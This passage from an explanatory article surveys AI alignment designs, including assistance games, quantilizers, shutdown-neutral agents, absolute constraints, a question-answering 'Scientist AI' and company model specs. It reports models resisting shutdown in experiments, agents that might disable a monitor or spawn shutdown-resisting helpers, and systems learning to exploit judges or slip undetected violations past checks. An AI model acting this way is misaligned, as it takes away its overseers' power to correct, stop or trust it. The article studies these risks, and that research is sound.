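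With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its changes early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next action. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare the assistant's possible actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues also needed a simulated person for the assistant to practice with. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people, trained a model to imitate those people, and combined the model with planning so that it built at about the speed of a real person. They then compared assistants working with this simulated person.

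| Assistant | Simulated person's actions per house | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| none | 245 | – |
| trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

People rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The theory predicts this behavior, since the machine treats a correction as evidence about the goal.

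Small changes to the reward could undo this. While trying to make the standard method work, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous because an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

The experiment also avoids the hardest part of Russell's problem. The assistant couldn't see the plan, but the training program used it to calculate the reward, and nobody has such a plan for most of what people want. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest collecting many task descriptions, having one model play the user, and having another judge whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions. If the judge used tests hidden from the user, the assistant would also have a reason to fix bugs that the user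 would miss.

But the judge's verdict would be a proxy, and an assistant could learn to exploit it like any other proxy. The assistant could also learn a goal that merely correlated with good verdicts in training. The off-switch theorem applies to a machine that maximizes the person's expected utility, and training a model on assistance games doesn't guarantee that it will do so.

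## Designs that give up maximizing a single utility function

A machine in an assistance game still maximizes the expected value of one utility function, though it has to learn what that function is. Other designs give up this maximizing, either by keeping a goal but changing how the system chooses or by changing what the system is for. All of them sacrifice some performance, so developers who train for performance might end up with something close to a maximizer anyway.

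### Choosing at random among the better actions

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the better actions instead of taking the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates why taking the best action can be dangerous with the example of a machine that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

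A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives each action a probability before any optimization. For example, this could be the probability that a person doing the same job would take the action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the highest-ranked ones, up to a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks among them in proportion to their original probabilities. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so if harm is never negative,

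expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of a random pick from the base distribution

For example, of the 1,000 policies that illustrated Goldilocks' law, 900 achieve little, 99 are helpful, and one gets the highest score by exploiting a loophole.

| q | Policies left | Chance of the loophole | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 100 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.88 |
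| 1% | 10 | 10% | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Suppose the loophole does 1,000 units of harm and the other policies do none. A random pick then does 1 unit of harm on average, the quantilizer with q at 10% does 10, and a maximizer does 1,000. The quantilizer limits expected harm even if its designers don't know which policy contains the loophole. Satisficing gives no such guarantee, because the first option that is good enough might be the harmful one.

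The same cap applies to benefits. If only one in a billion of the actions people might try would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q at 1% has at most a one in 10 million chance of choosing a cure. The cap also weakens over a series of choices. An agent that quantilizes each of ten steps separately, with q at 10%, can make a harmful sequence up to 10 billion times as likely as it is in the base distribution. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but the base distribution gives almost no probability to a plan much better than anything people would think of.

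Competition would push developers to lower q, because the average score keeps rising as q falls, even after the true value starts to drop. Further training on results would have a similar effect without anyone changing q, since it makes high-scoring choices more likely. A quantilizer therefore stays safe only if someone chooses a value of q and keeps to it.

### No preference about when to shut down

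Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes using incomplete preferences to stop agents from resisting shutdown. He would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories (possible lives of the agent) of the same length. Such an agent might prefer earning $200 by noon to earning $100 by noon, but have no preference between either of these and earning $1,000 by midnight. By "no preference" he means that the agent sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other.

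Thornley's agent has a preferential gap between runs of different lengths, like the one a person may have between a military career and the priesthood. A large enough raise would probably settle the person's choice, but no improvement, however large, gives the agent a preference.

Real agents can rarely pick the moment of their shutdown, but they can make an early one more or less likely. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, his agent chooses option X over option Y whenever

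Σₗ u(X | l) > Σₗ u(Y | l)

where l runs over the possible lengths, which must be the same for both options, and u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the run has length l. An ordinary maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Thornley's agent leaves these probabilities out, so it behaves as if nothing it did could affect when it shuts down.

Suppose an agent will earn $10 if someone switches it off tonight and $70 if it runs all week, and the two are equally likely. It could spend $2 to block the switch, which would raise its chance of running all week to 99%.

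| | Earnings by tonight | Earnings over the week | Expected earnings | Sum without probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 70 | 40 | 80 |
| Block the switch | 8 | 68 | 67.4 | 76 |

Thornley's agent leaves the switch alone, whereas a maximizer blocks it. His agent still has a reason to work well, because earning more at either length raises its sum.

### Training agents to be neutral

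Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training such agents and tested it on simple ones. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then applied it to neural networks. Their agents collect coins in small grids, and each grid has a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays the same grid 32 times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, a coin worth c earns a reward of

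λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, k is the number of possible lengths, a is how many times it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, runs come in two lengths, and the agent chose the short run in the first two rounds. If it collects everything it can in round three, another short run earns 0.9 and a long run earns 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The agent therefore gains by varying its choice, but without a memory it can only do that by choosing at random.

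Cullen and colleagues tested the agents on 200 new grids and measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing both equally often. Ordinary agents scored 0, while the specially trained ones scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. The specially trained agents also collected about 74% of the coins available in runs of the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

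A later version of the experiments, *Towards shutdownable agents*, used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 500 test questions, a model could accept a lower score at every run length in exchange for a better chance of a longer run. Training cut the average probability of doing this from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The training questions did not involve chance in this way, so the effect of training generalized. But the models only picked from a list of options, and a 23% chance of interfering with shutdown is far too high for a safety measure.

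Llama also learned to avoid influencing shutdown even when influencing it would have improved its score at every length. Qwen did influence shutdown in such cases. The theory allows this, which reveals a gap in the proposal. If disabling a monitoring program would speed up an agent's work and also make shutdown less likely, Thornley's agent has a reason to disable it. The agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown, if they would be useful however long it ran, although exact copies of itself would be as neutral about shutdown as it is.

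### What neutrality costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutral agents perform badly when a longer run would let them do more. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three steps and puts a second coin within reach. A fully neutral agent presses the button only half the time, and would do the same if the longer run brought a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not count this loss, as they acknowledge, because it compares an agent only with the best it could do in a run of the same length.

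Thorstad also doubts that the sacrifice is necessary. His dog wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to, and an AI system could similarly want to keep running until someone asks it to stop. He discusses experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, in which 13 models solved math problems after a warning that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rates fell to 2%, 0% and 72%, respectively. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over any other cut its rate to 2%.

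These results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. They are weaker evidence of how a system with a strong goal of its own would behave, and Thornley intends his design as a backup for that case.

Thornley's agent can keep its incomplete preferences without losing money by making a plan and sticking to it. Ordinary training is a bigger threat to its neutrality between run lengths. In every grid, the agents that Cullen and colleagues trained with the usual reward learned to prefer one run length. If a company trained a neutral agent further on long tasks with ordinary rewards, the agent would probably learn to prefer longer runs.

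### Absolute constraints

Designers could also forbid certain acts, whatever they would achieve. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues that if an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is far more likely to have the wrong goal than to be right. The agent he proposes first compares actions by how badly they violate its duties, and considers their other consequences only to break ties. Its duties could include obeying a shutdown command and leaving the off switch alone, even if it would prefer to keep running.

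It is hard to decide how a rule against killing should treat small risks. A rule that forbids only acts certain to kill someone would permit an act with a 99% chance of killing, while a rule against any risk of killing would forbid driving to the supermarket.

Barrington proposes calculating the expected violation and rounding it. If the agent rounds expected killings to the nearest tenth, a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, so the agent may drive. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people amounts to 1,000 expected killings, which doesn't round to zero. A rule that ignored every one-in-a-million chance would ignore both risks.

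Rounding leads to some strange choices. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, firing would kill her, but not firing would lead to many other deaths. Otherwise, firing would only scare her. The 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, so if enough lives are at stake, Ronnie should pull the trigger. Yet if he knew which chamber was in position, he would refuse to fire, whichever one it was. This violates the independence axiom, so no utility function fits his choices.

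Barrington finds Ronnie's behavior reasonable for someone with absolute duties. But Barrington's rule also gives Ronnie a reason not to check the revolver, because after checking he would never fire, and the other people might die. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer, by contrast, never loses by looking at free information before it acts. An AI system that followed Barrington's rule might avoid finding out how dangerous its plans were.

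Small risks also add up. A hundred independent acts, each with a 1% chance of killing someone, together have a 63% chance of causing at least one death. Barrington suggests that an agent should round more finely after it has already taken risks. It is less clear how a million copies of the same model should divide the risk they may take.

One way to train such a system is to penalize it for taking a forbidden risk even when nothing goes wrong. For example, a medical system would lose reward for recommending a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient recovered. Another way is to train one module to maximize reward and a separate module to veto its unacceptable plans. Barrington argues that training would not push either system back to maximizing expected value, because breaking a duty would never increase its reward. That is true if the penalty or veto catches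 every violation. If it misses some, training rewards the system for finding the violations that go undetected, and Barrington expects such systems to look for loopholes.

### A system that only answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that doesn't pursue goals. It generates theories to explain what it observes and uses them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions, and it can do nothing else. If someone asks whether a drug works, a pretrained language model predicts what people would write, whereas the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the drug works.

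People could still use the Scientist AI to build an agent, because it supplies the probabilities for an expected-utility calculation. A company could write a short program that lists a thousand possible actions, gets the Scientist AI's estimate of how likely each one is to double the company's revenue, carries out the one with the highest probability, and repeats. The program and the Scientist AI would together maximize a misspecified objective, though neither would do so alone.

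The system might also influence the world through its answers, since a prediction that a bank will fail can make it fail. If developers scored its published predictions against what happened afterward, training would favor predictions that make themselves come true. They could avoid this by never training the system on events that its answers might have affected, but it would then have less recent data to learn from. Bengio and colleagues discuss how a Scientist AI might acquire agency, by design or by accident, and how to reduce the risk.

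They also suggest using it to monitor AI agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a monitor less powerful than the agent couldn't reliably block every harmful request, and that if the monitor were equally capable, people would have no clear reason to use the agent. They might still use the agent because they want a system to do their work as well as answer questions about it. That demand also gives customers an incentive to write the short program, so they may push the design toward maximization even if its training doesn't.

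### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept systems that act, but propose that each system follow standards appropriate to its role rather than maximize the satisfaction of one person's preferences or everyone's combined. The people a system affects would negotiate its standards.

A tax-preparation system, for example, would claim every deduction the law allows and refuse to file a false return, like a good accountant. It wouldn't weigh its client's wish to pay less against other people's wish for public services. This avoids comparing one person's utility with another's, because different systems can serve different people within agreed limits. A system's preferences could also be consistent within each task without fitting a single utility function across all tasks.

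But people who disagree about values often disagree about norms too, and a few may have more power than everyone else in negotiating them. Norms are also hard to specify for a general-purpose assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold it to the ideal of a good assistant, which leaves a great deal to judgment.

An AI that follows norms can still be under pressure to maximize, because most roles include a purpose. An accountant who follows every rule but never finds a deduction does the job badly. Developers would therefore train an AI that prepares tax returns on results as well as conduct, and the money it saves is easier to measure than its honesty. If their checks missed one false return in every hundred, training could teach the AI to file the kind they miss.

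### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

AI companies have begun to write norms for their own models, though without the broad negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic has its constitution for Claude.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, but it doesn't mean literal obedience. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may consider that the user once said she wanted predictable hours, as long as it tells her it is doing so and lets her correct it.

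The model may also point out that she might regret sending an angry email. But thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made. In an assistance game, by contrast, a machine that was sure enough of her preferences could act on them without asking.

OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to follow a chain of command instead of pursuing the best overall result. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not the models'. OpenAI sets the limits, developers give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within the bounds set by both. The October version of the Spec also tells models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown.

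Within these limits, models still have to predict what their actions will do to minimize harm or control side effects, and they must make trade-offs when the values conflict. Some rules are closer to absolute constraints. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that nobody should ever use the company's models to facilitate severe harms such as violence, and thezvi reports that the new version leaves these red lines unchanged. Such red lines also make small risks hard to handle, since almost any chemistry lesson slightly increases the chance that someone will make a weapon.

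Anthropic's constitution relies more on character than OpenAI's Model Spec does. thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action, and thinks the difference may have grown now that OpenAI has removed instructions such as those to love humanity and be curious. A model that relies on character has to decide more for itself, and good judgment includes thinking about what an action will cause. The constitution therefore probably leaves more room than the Model Spec for judging consequences, but a person of good character doesn't simply add up the consequences and choose the action with the highest total.

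Neither document prevents training from rewarding something else. If developers score a model only on whether it completes long tasks, it can learn to break any rule that the scoring doesn't check. How the documents explain their rules may also matter, as it did in Kutasov and colleagues' training examples. In thezvi's view, many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model much about difficult cases.

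Under one of the new rules, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even during a test, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. The rule covers situations like the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the updated document, and says it is exploring training methods to help them learn its principles.
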